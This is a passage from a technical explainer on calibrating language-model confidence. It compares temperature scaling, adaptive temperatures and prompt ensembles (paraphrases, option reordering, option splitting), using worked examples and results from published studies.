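Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes an answer, whatever the logits. If Wz + b always has the same top option as z, then W and b must have the form

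$$W = cI + \mathbf{1}a^{\top}, \qquad b = g\mathbf{1}$$

where I is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of ones, a is any list of numbers, and g is a constant. The terms with a and g add the same amount to every logit, so softmax cancels them and only c remains. A more flexible correction must therefore either be nonlinear or risk changing some answers.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer a model ranks first, and this is sometimes a drawback. Suppose a model always gives option A a logit that is 1 too high, regardless of the question. Subtracting 1 from that logit would remove the bias and correct some answers, but no temperature can do this.

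Mattei and Loureiro also describe temperature scaling as the smallest change that reaches a given level of uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Of all the distributions q with entropy h, the closest to the original distribution p is a temperature-scaled version of p. "Closest" means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence:

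$$\min_q \sum_{k} q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k = h$$

The result requires a single top option and no probabilities of zero. In one of their examples, the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with an entropy of about 0.36. The nearest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is about 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which temperature scaling gives at T ≈ 2.7.

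This is a good reason to use a temperature once the right entropy for a question is known, but it doesn't help find that entropy. A single T also sets the entropy of every question at once. The result applies only to a single choice among fixed options. When a model writes longer text, raising the temperature at each token can lower the entropy of the whole text.

### What it repairs

A single temperature can undo uniform sharpening. If post-training multiplied every logit by 2.5 and did nothing else, T = 2.5 would restore the base model's probabilities exactly.

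In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model seemed very poorly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They noted that in earlier work on gender bias, RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They called the temperature test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature could not fix.

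The DPO example in the previous section shows how that could happen. The starting model gave both responses equal probability, and training raised the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Setting T = 1/β, which is 10 at the common setting of β = 0.1, would undo this exactly. But if the starting model already favoured one response, its original odds would multiply the result, and the same temperature would flatten them too, so no single temperature would suit every pair of responses.

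Even so, temperature scaling has a good record. Xiao and colleagues chose it as their main baseline because earlier studies of language models had consistently found it the most effective calibration method.

### Two groups with the same confidence

The main limitation of temperature scaling is that one temperature cannot calibrate groups of questions that have the same logits but different chances of a right answer. Suppose a model answers 200 yes/no questions, all with 0.95 confidence. It gets 95 of the 100 questions in group A right, but only 55 of the 100 in group B. Group A needs no correction, and group B needs a temperature of about 14.7.

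Overall accuracy is 0.75, and log loss is lowest when the shared confidence equals that figure. The best temperature is therefore

$$T = \frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{\ln(0.75/0.25)} \approx 2.68$$

The table compares this correction with the ideal one, which gives each group its own accuracy as its confidence.

| Correction | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
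| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.2275 | 0.787 |
| T = 2.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| Each group's accuracy | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.1475 | 0.443 |

Temperature scaling brings overall ECE to zero, but confidence is now 0.20 too low in group A, which was perfectly calibrated before, and 0.20 too high in group B, where the error was twice as large. The Brier score and log loss improve because one large error raises them more than two moderate ones do, but both remain well above their ideal values.

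The remaining error affects decisions. At the earlier threshold of 0.8, accepting a wrong answer loses 4 units and setting aside a right one loses 1. With the original model's confidences, a user would accept every answer and lose 200 units on the 50 wrong ones. After temperature scaling, no answer clears the threshold, so the user would set them all aside and lose 150 units on the 150 right ones. With the ideal confidences, the user would accept only group A, losing 20 units on its five wrong answers and 55 on the right answers set aside in group B, for a total of 75.

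No other T would help, because questions with identical logits have identical probabilities at every temperature. On yes/no questions, temperature scaling also keeps all answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC cannot change. With more options, the order can shift a little. At T = 2, an answer at 0.64 whose three rivals have 0.12 each falls to about 0.44, while an answer at 0.60 with nearly all the rest on one rival falls only to about 0.53. The shift depends on how the rivals share the probability, and may or may not improve the ranking.

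Separating the two groups requires information beyond the logits from that one prompt, such as the subject of the question, the model's internal state or its answers to other prompts.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the best temperature varies in practice. It compares a Llama model's probabilities with the distributions of answers in a dataset based on the game show Family Feud. The average distance between them was 0.22 originally, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions, and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. The last figure is a best case, because choosing those temperatures required knowing the true distribution for every question, including the test questions.

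### Labels from the deployment setting

The two groups also show why a temperature may not carry over to new data. Even with the same model, the best T depends on the mix of questions. When the groups are the same size, the best T is 2.68. If group A made up 80% of the questions, overall accuracy would be 0.87 and the best T about 1.55. If group A made up 20%, accuracy would be 0.63 and the best T about 5.5.

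In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on four preference-trained models, using questions from MMLU, two science benchmarks and a medical exam. They fitted one temperature on other questions from the same collection and another on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with example answers. The table gives top-answer ECE.

| Model | No correction | T from the same collection | T from Alpaca |
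|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

With suitable labels, a single temperature brought ECE below 0.06 in every model. The temperature fitted on Alpaca made two models' calibration worse than it was without correction, and barely helped Mistral. This is a severe test, because Alpaca differs from the test questions in both format and subject. Kadavath and colleagues had more success using one temperature for three evaluations, so a temperature may transfer better between similar tasks.

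Jin and colleagues instead change the model's weights, using a training method called CALM that encourages higher entropy while preserving performance on the training data. CALM training on Alpaca gave a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on Alpaca for every model except Olmo, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. When both methods could use questions from the test collection, temperature scaling gave the lower ECE for all four models. Someone with labelled examples from the deployment setting therefore has little reason to retrain the model just to improve the calibration of its top answers. For those without such labels, a method called Thermometer predicts a temperature for a new task from its unlabelled questions.

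### Questions with more than one plausible answer

On ambiguous inputs, temperature scaling can also correct the confidence in the top answer but leave the rest of the distribution wrong. Suppose A and B are each correct half the time on a certain kind of four-option question, but the model gives A a logit of 5 and the others 0. A temperature of about 4.6 lowers A's probability to 0.50, as it should. But B, C and D split the other 0.50 equally, so each gets about 0.17, when B should get 0.50 and C and D should get 0.

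Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that this error can become very large. Their theorem covers classification problems with a large number of classes k, all roughly equally common, in which a fixed proportion of the classes each overlap with a few others. It also makes two assumptions about the model:

- At every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds each of the others by more than ln k, and the other logits differ from one another by no more than a constant.
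- The logit of the labelled class changes little close to a training example, so the model remains confident there.

Where classes overlap, such a model is nearly certain of one class although two or more are possible. Raising the temperature spreads probability over all k classes, although only a few are plausible. Even with the best temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from those probabilities grows in proportion to ln k, which is no better than guessing uniformly.

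The theorem has limited bearing on language models answering exam questions. It concerns a large number of classes, while these questions have only four options. A model that has read most of its training text only once or a few times also may not be nearly certain of every training example. Finally, anyone who uses only the top answer's confidence can ignore errors in how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

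The experiments use synthetic data and images, not text. In the hardest synthetic test, where the two classes were almost identical, the temperature-scaled model had a log loss of 4.30. A very high temperature would have made every prediction about 50/50, for a log loss of about ln 2, or 0.69, so the fitted temperature must have been far from the best one. The same problem appears on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, where log loss reached 5.95 at the highest level of label noise, compared with 2.30 for uniform guessing. These results may be due more to poor fitting than to any limit of temperature scaling, although this does not affect the proof.

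### Disagreement among human labellers

Ambiguity also affects the labels used to fit the temperature. In ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset, 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Developers usually keep only the majority label, so an item with 70 of 100 people in agreement looks as certain as a unanimous one. If a model always predicts the majority label on items with 70% agreement, its calibrated confidence is 1 when measured against majority labels but only 0.70 when measured against the individual judgments.

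Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, proved that majority labels make the fitted temperature too low when the model's confidence already exceeds the share of people who agree. They fitted temperatures to half of ChaosNLI and tested them on the other half, using two language models already fine-tuned for natural language inference. They measured ECE against individual judgments drawn at random.

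| Labels used to fit T | ECE, RoBERTa-Large (%) | ECE, DeBERTa-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| Majority label | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| All judgments | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| One random judgment per item | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Majority label, smoothed | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Each correction uses a single temperature, so most of the error left by the majority-label fit came from the labels. Fitting to one random judgment per item worked as well as fitting to all 100, because these judgments together reflect the disagreement across the whole set. The method in the last row needs no individual judgments. It spreads part of each majority label's weight evenly across all the labels, in proportion to the model's average uncertainty about the majority labels.

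Tao and colleagues also predicted a separate temperature for each item from four features of the logits, while still fitting to majority labels. ECE was 11.4% and 13.1%, slightly worse than with one temperature, so the added flexibility did not make up for the wrong labels.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Temperatures fitted to the full distribution of judgments were 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as those fitted to single labels. Using single labels worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.079 on ChaosNLI but only 0.003 on images. However, Dogah's two temperatures came from different sets of examples and minimised different losses, so the gap may not be entirely due to the labels. Tao and colleagues make the cleaner comparison. The language models in both studies are classifiers from the BERT family,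 far smaller than current chat models.

How much this matters depends on the task. When the goal is to predict how people will judge something, the model should predict their disagreement too. On an exam question with one correct answer, a labeller who disagrees with the key is usually wrong, and fitting the temperature to the key is appropriate.

### Prompts that contain examples

A base model can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* that temperature scaling worked poorly in this setting. They tested LLaMA-2-7B with zero to eight examples on four classification tasks and fitted the temperature in three ways: once without examples, once for each number of examples, and separately for each prompt.

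Fitting the temperature separately for each prompt worked best or nearly tied for best on all four tasks. The table shows this method's ECE, averaged over the six example counts. It also includes scaling-binning, which fits a scaling function, sorts the results into ten bins and replaces each confidence with its bin's average.

| Task | No correction | Temperature per prompt | Scaling-binning per prompt |
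|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| CB (inference) | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.099 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.014 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE on every task, but only by about 12% to 29%. Scaling-binning lowered it much more on three of the four tasks. Some of that advantage may come from using ECE, which does not penalise a method for giving many answers the same confidence, and the comparison includes no Brier scores or AUROC.

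Zhang and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may have different properties from ordinary supervised learning. The gain from fitting a temperature to each prompt separately suggests, more specifically, that the right temperature depends on the prompt's wording and examples. A developer who changes the prompt may need to refit the temperature.

### A different temperature for every token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses these limits by letting the temperature vary. A small added network takes as input the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and predicts a temperature for the next token. Two questions can have the same logits for A, B, C and D but different hidden states, so this method could in principle separate the two groups in the earlier example. All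 the logits at each step still share one temperature, so the method never changes which token is most likely.

Xie and colleagues train the added network on general instructions with example answers, and leave the original model as it is. Their loss for one token is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\ln p_y & \text{if the top token is correct} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{|V|}\ln p_i & \text{if the top token is wrong} \end{cases}$$

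where p_y is the probability of the correct token, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A correct prediction pushes the temperature down, as ordinary log loss would. A wrong prediction pushes the probabilities toward a uniform distribution. Xie and colleagues argue that ordinary log loss can increase confidence in a wrong prediction, which this version avoids.

The table gives results on MMLU for three chat models. Both kinds of temperature come from the same general instructions, with no MMLU labels.

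| Model | Measure | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ECE | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | Brier score | 0.313 | 0.295 | 0.227 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | ECE | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | Brier score | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | ECE | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | Brier score | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.211 |

Adaptive temperatures roughly halved the ECE left by a single temperature. Unlike a single temperature, they also brought the smaller Llama model's Brier score below 0.249, the score of a forecaster that always states the base rate. On TriviaQA, a set of free-response trivia questions, the improvement over a single temperature was large for that model but slight for the other two, and the larger Llama model's Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.200.

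Much of the gain seems to come from the new loss. When Xie and colleagues trained the same added network for Llama 2 7B with ordinary log loss, ECE on MMLU was 0.226. Varying the temperature accounts for the drop from 0.270 to 0.226, and changing the loss accounts for the larger drop from 0.226 to 0.125. They did not try the new loss with a single temperature, so it is unclear how much of the second drop depends on varying the temperature. They also do not report AUROC, which would directly measure whether the method improves discrimination.

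The method takes more work than fitting one temperature. The best version of the added network is a full transformer layer, which slows the model only slightly but needs training on a large set of example answers. The developer must also choose α. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, but Xie and colleagues used 0.5 because higher values began to hurt results on TriviaQA. The network also needs the model's hidden states, so users cannot apply it to a closed model that returns only text or probabilities.

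## How to build an ensemble from one model and many prompts

Prompt ensembles work only because a language model's outputs change with prompt details that should not matter, such as a dash in place of a colon. If two groups of questions have the same logits under one prompt, no temperature can give them different confidence, but their logits may differ under a second prompt.

### How far harmless changes move the answers

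Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the capitalization, spacing or separators in a prompt can change a model's accuracy considerably. In *When Punctuation Matters* (2025), Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, varying only the layout, for example by writing the options as "A)" or as "1." The table gives results for ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. Spread is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst layouts, averaged over the tasks.

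| Model | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 |

The two large models were much steadier, although on some tasks their spread still reached 8 to 10 points.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of prompt changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst of the word-level changes, which included typos, split words and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning). The worst paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

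Average accuracy can hide much of the effect, because a model may get 80% of questions right under every prompt but a different 80% each time. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. If the model answers question i correctly under a share a_i of the prompts, and its overall accuracy is A, the prompts' share of the variance on N questions is

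$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(1-a_i)}{A(1-A)}$$

This share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. At 80% accuracy, a share of one half could mean that the model answers 64% of the questions correctly with every prompt, 4% with none, and 32% with half of them. The figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs.

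Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave Gemma 2 9B a set of science questions through 12 templates. When they picked the option with the highest log-likelihood, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. This helps people who only want an answer, but not those who use the confidence in an answer letter, which comes from the same kind of score that proved unstable. Written answers also varied with the template. Human annotators checked samples from six benchmarks and found that on 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

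*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) measures most directly how much the probabilities change between prompts. Seven vision-language models labeled inputs as safe or unsafe, using 15 prompts that differed in wording and in what the model could write after the label. For a typical input, the probability of "unsafe" had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Inputs with a larger spread, or dispersion, were misclassified more often.

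### One model in place of several

Ensembles were a standard way to improve the calibration of neural networks long before chat models. In the classical version, a developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Their predictions tend to differ most on inputs unlike the training data, so averaging lowers confidence most there. Training and running several copies of a large language model costs too much for most developers.

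In *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (2023), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues proposed building an ensemble by varying the prompt instead of the model. Their method, CAPE, creates variants by paraphrasing the template or permuting the answer options. It needs no further training, and the model can process the variants in a batch. The researchers reported that CAPE significantly improved calibration for instruction-tuned models.

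According to Weng and colleagues, the CAPE paper also reports that single prompts with a temperature tuned for each dataset could achieve a lower ECE than the untuned ensemble. The comparison is uneven, because fitting a temperature takes labelled examples and the ensemble used none. Still, it suggests that averaging over prompts does not always remove as much overconfidence as a well-fitted temperature. A developer with labelled examples can also combine the two methods, averaging over prompts and fitting a temperature.

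Prompt ensembles are also less able than classical ensembles to reveal mistakes learned in training. All the predictions come from the same weights, so if the model learned a false fact, it will probably repeat it under every wording. Varying the prompt can reveal only whether an answer depends on the wording, so it cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

### The procedure

For a multiple-choice question, building a prompt ensemble takes six steps:

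1. Write several variants of the prompt, by hand or with a language model.
2. Check that each variant leaves the task and the correct answer unchanged.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the logits of the option letters.
4. Match each letter to the option it stands for in that variant.
5. Apply softmax to these logits, so that each variant's probabilities add up to 1.
6. Average each option's probability over the variants.

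With R variants, the result for option k is

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_{r,k} $$

where p_{r,k} is the probability, from step 5, of whichever letter stands for option k in variant r. The ensemble's answer is the option with the highest average, and that average is its confidence. Unlike temperature scaling, this procedure can change the answer, so it can raise or lower accuracy as well as calibration. The arithmetic mean in step 6 is the simplest pooling rule, though not the only one.

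The order of the last two steps, renormalising and averaging, matters. Suppose that under one prompt a model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20. Under another prompt it gives "A" 0.02 and "B" 0.08, because it nearly always begins with some other word. Renormalising each prompt first gives option A probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20, which average 0.475, so the answer is B. Averaging the raw probabilities first and then renormalising gives A about 0.69, so the answer is A, because the second prompt puts little probability on either option and therefore has little weight in the average.

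Renormalising first gives every prompt the same weight, which seems wrong when the model puts little total probability on the answer letters. A low total could instead be treated as a warning sign, though Weng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how much the total varied across prompts and how often the model made mistakes.

### Rewording the template

A template applies to every question in a task, so a developer can write the reworded versions once and read them all. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, all 15 templates told the model to begin with "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, so the researchers could read the probabilities at the same point each time. Five templates allowed only this label, five allowed a short explanation after it, and five allowed a continuation in a set format.

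Differences between these three groups accounted for only 13% of the variance across prompts. The other 87% came from wording differences within groups, such as "Decide whether" in place of "Classify". Prompts therefore do not need to be very different to produce different probabilities, at least for these models and this task.

### Rephrasing the question

A developer can also keep the template and rephrase the question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that a model may give very different distributions of answers to prompts with the same meaning, so its uncertainty under one phrasing may differ from its uncertainty about what the question means. They found that sampling over paraphrases improved calibration.

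Every question needs its own paraphrases, so a language model usually writes them. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested whether the instructions given to that model matter. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 versions of each robot command. One set of instructions let it replace the words "pick" and "place", and the other two required it to keep them. The ensemble had a lower calibration error than a single prompt under all three sets.

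The main danger is a paraphrase that changes the question. For example, rewriting "Which of these is the most likely cause?" as "Which of these could be a cause?" may make several options correct. An ensemble that includes both versions averages answers to two different questions, so its lower confidence reflects the rewriting rather than the model's uncertainty.

Step 2 can use Romanou and colleagues' test, under which a change preserves meaning if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to find it. They had a language model check 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled smaller samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the change kept all the crucial information. This suggests that automatic rewording is fairly safe for exam-style questions, but it is less reassuring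 for legal or medical text, where a small change in wording can matter more.

A change to a prompt can preserve its meaning without being useful in an ensemble. Typos usually preserve the meaning but consistently lower accuracy, so including them would add worse predictions. Paraphrases lowered accuracy much less for most of the models in *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a language model standardises the wording when it paraphrases. If so, automatic paraphrases may also be too similar to one another to reveal much uncertainty.

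### Reordering the options

Permuting the options changes only their positions and letters, not their wording. This targets the tendency of some models to favour an option because of where it appears in the list.

Suppose a question has two options, and on content alone the model favours X over Y by 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80 for X. The model also triples the odds of whichever option comes first. When X is first, its odds are 12 to 1 and its probability is 0.923. When X is second, its odds are 4 to 3 and its probability is 0.571. The arithmetic mean of these two probabilities is 0.747, which is closer to 0.80 than either of them.

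No single temperature can correct a bias toward one position. A temperature of 1.79 would lower 0.923 to 0.80, but it would also lower 0.571 to 0.54, further from its correct value.

Reordering can also change the answer. If the content favours X by only 2 to 1, the same bias gives X a probability of 0.857 when it is first and 0.40 when it is second. If X is correct, a developer who listed Y first would get the wrong answer. The average over the two orders is 0.629, so the ensemble answers X.

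The calculation works only if it averages the probabilities for each option, whichever letter that option has. In the 4-to-1 example, A stands for X in one order and Y in the other. Averaging by letter would give A a value of 0.676, which is not the probability of either option.

Four options have 24 possible orders, but a developer rarely needs them all. Moving the last option to the front three times gives four orders, counting the original, and every option appears once in every position. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) instead draws ten of the possible orders at random in its version of CAPE and averages the probabilities. *Thermometer* (2024) also describes CAPE as a method that permutes options, although the original includes paraphrases of the template as well. Some questions can't be reordered as written, because an option such as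 "Both A and B" stops making sense when the options it refers to move. A developer must rewrite that option or leave the question out.

### Changing the solved examples

If the prompt contains solved examples, a developer can create variants by choosing different ones or changing their order. The choice of examples also affects which templates work. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) found that adding more examples, selected by the same method, could significantly change the ranking of the best templates.

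Unlike the others, this kind of variant needs labelled examples, but it may need only a few. Twenty are enough for five prompts with four different examples each, whereas fitting a temperature to 20 questions is unreliable. Each added example makes the prompt longer and more expensive to run.

### Splitting the options into groups

In *Self-Ensemble*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) create variants by showing the model only some of the options at a time, to address the difficulty small models have with long lists. On QASC, a set of science questions, the average accuracy of three models fell from 89.9% with two options to 66.8% with eight, although the questions were otherwise the same. Some decline is expected, since the accuracy of random guessing falls from 50% to 12.5%. The models also became less confident in their correct answers and more confident in their wrong ones.

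Self-Ensemble splits the options at random into equal groups and prompts the model with the question and one group at a time. It then repeats the process with new random groups and averages each option's probabilities. For the eight options in QASC, the researchers used two groups of four and repeated the split 20 times.

One group in each split does not contain the correct answer, so the model has to favour a wrong option there. The method still works because the groups change from split to split. Suppose the correct option gets 0.90 in every group, and a tempting wrong option gets 0.05 when it shares a group with the correct one and 0.90 when it doesn't. With two groups of four, the two options share a group in three-sevenths of the random splits. The wrong option therefore averages about 0.54, compared with 0.90 for the correct one.

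The table gives accuracy averaged over the QASC benchmark and parts of TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. The comparison method, vector scaling, multiplies each letter's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant. This can correct a preference for a letter, but it needs labelled examples.

| Model | All options at once (%) | Vector scaling (%) | Self-Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.40 | 64.85 | 68.67 |
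| Mistral 7B | 46.93 | 50.50 | 58.52 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.00 | 63.01 | 68.05 |

Self-Ensemble raised accuracy by about 8 points on average without any labels. Splitting the options into smaller groups may explain only part of this gain, because each new split also changes the options' positions and letters. Xu and colleagues did not compare the method with an ensemble that reorders the full list.

Self-Ensemble's effect on calibration is harder to judge. Confidence rose on correct answers and fell on wrong ones, which suggests better discrimination, but the paper does not report ECE. The averages also are not probabilities over the full list. Each group's probabilities add up to 1, so with two groups the averages for all eight options add up to 2. In the example above, the correct option and the tempting one already total 1.44. Dividing every average by 2 would fix the total but would cap each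 option's confidence at 0.50, even if the model were certain of it in every group that included it. Self-Ensemble is a good way to choose an answer from a long list, but its scores need further correction before anyone uses them as confidence.

### When one template is bad

Averaging also lets a single bad template spoil the result. Suppose that on a yes/no question, a good template gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 and a bad template gives it 0.05. Two good templates and one bad one average 0.48, so the ensemble gets the question wrong. Adding two more good templates raises the average to 0.57, and the ensemble gets it right.

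A small ensemble can therefore do worse than a single prompt. If 20% of all templates are bad in this way, a random template gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Three random templates give the wrong answer 49% of the time, because one bad template's extreme confidence outweighs two good templates. The error rate is 26% for five templates and 12% for ten. If each template instead cast one vote, an ensemble of three would fail only when at least two were bad, about 10% of the time.

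Voronov and colleagues saw this instability when they tested 21 models on four classification tasks. They used templates that combined different labels and separators, and averaged the probabilities across templates, a method they call template ensembles. Very small ensembles sometimes lost accuracy when they included a poor template. For most models, accuracy peaked at four or five templates. On SST-2, a sentiment task, using five templates raised the average accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation between random choices of template from 14 points to 1.

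Seleznyov and colleagues got a less favourable result from the same method. Template ensembles significantly reduced the spread for four of their eight open-weight models, but accuracy was lower than with ordinary prompts. In the individual predictions, they found that one of the formats sometimes performed badly and pulled the average down.

The two papers use different baselines, which may explain part of the conflict. Voronov and colleagues compare the ensemble with the average accuracy of single templates, which bad templates pull down. Seleznyov and colleagues use the median over formats, which a few bad ones hardly affect. An ensemble can easily score above the average but below the median. When Seleznyov and colleagues replaced averaging with a majority vote for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the spread fell in 19 of 20 cases and accuracy rose very slightly.

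Removing bad templates in advance would help, but no one has found a reliable way to recognise them without labelled data. Voronov and colleagues found no template labels or separators that consistently did badly, and parts that did poorly elsewhere sometimes combined into one of the best templates. A template's performance on one model is also a poor guide to its performance on another. When the researchers ranked 30 templates for each model, only a few pairs of models shared seven or more of their ten best.

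*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that ask language models to grade text. None of the features it examined, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb, predicted how well different models agreed under a prompt. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but here too developers could not have used these features to tell which prompts would work. Without labels, a developer can guard against bad templates by using at least five. With labels, a developer can drop the bad ones or give them less weight.

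### What the extra queries cost

An ensemble of ten prompts needs ten queries for every question, while temperature scaling needs labelled examples once, to fit the temperature, and then adds almost no computation to each query.

Batching the prompts reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. A graphics processor can run several prompts at once, so ten variants may take little longer than one if it has spare capacity. A busy server has none, so each ensemble takes capacity from other users' queries.

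Starting every prompt variant with the same text saves computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for the opening text do not depend on what follows and can be stored and reused. Suppose each prompt contains a 1,000-token passage and 100 tokens that differ between variants. If the passage comes first, the model processes 2,000 tokens for ten variants instead of 11,000. If the reworded instructions come first, the calculations for everything after them must be repeated. Permuting the answer options keeps most of the saving, because the options usually come near the end, but changing the solved examples loses most of it, because they usually come at the start.

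Xu and colleagues extend the idea by putting the question and all the groups of options into one long input. They change the model's attention mask, which controls the earlier tokens each token can draw on, so that each group can draw on the question and itself but not on the other groups. They also renumber the positions as if each group came directly after the question. One pass through the model then gives the same results as separate queries. Both changes are necessary. For Llama 3 8B on QASC, accuracy was 80.7% with both, 67.4% without the renumbering and 19.2% without the mask change. This method requires modifying the model's code, so it does not work through a commercial service.

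If the service also does not return probabilities, the developer has to estimate each distribution by sampling many answers to the same prompt. With ten option orders and 50 samples for each, a single question requires 500 answers.

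## What averaging does to confidence

Averaging over prompts uses no labels, so any improvement in calibration has to come from the way the variants disagree. The argument for it has four steps:

1. The variants all pose the same question.
2. The model's errors of confidence differ between variants.
3. Variants disagree more on questions that the model more often gets wrong.
4. The mean therefore lowers confidence mostly where it is too high.

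The two groups of yes/no questions from the discussion of temperature show how this could work. Under the original prompt, the model has 0.95 confidence in every answer, but it gets 95% of group A right and only 55% of group B. Suppose it now answers each question under ten variants, always with 0.95 confidence in whichever answer it picks. In group A all ten variants agree, so the mean stays at 0.95. In group B six variants give the original answer and four give the other one, which leaves the original answer a probability of 0.05. The mean is then

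$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

which is close to the group's accuracy of 0.55.

A single temperature cannot do this because it has to give both groups the same confidence. Averaging corrects the confidence for each question separately, using information from the other nine prompts. AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and the Brier score falls to 0.148, compared with 0.188 for the best temperature. ECE is 0.02, slightly worse than the best temperature's zero, but the averaged confidences are far more useful.

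The close match between 0.59 and 0.55 results from the numbers chosen for the example. If nine of the ten variants had agreed in group B, the mean would have been 0.86, still much too high. The procedure does not tie disagreement among variants to the error rate, so the benefit depends on how strongly the two are correlated in practice.

Disagreement also has to reach the answers themselves. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, point out that the confidence of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of its members:

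$$\max_k \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_{r,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \max_k p_{r,k}$$

When every prompt variant ranks the same option first, the confidence of the averaged prediction equals the variants' average confidence. For example, if three variants favour the same answer with confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.81, the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.90. If the model's accuracy on such questions is 0.60, that is still 0.30 too high, so averaging hardly helps.

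Cox and colleagues provide some support for the argument as a whole. They made Llama 2's sampled answers more varied either by raising the sampling temperature or by paraphrasing the question. Both methods improved calibration, but only raising the temperature reduced accuracy. Calibration also improved as they spread the samples over more diverse paraphrases.

### Objections to each step

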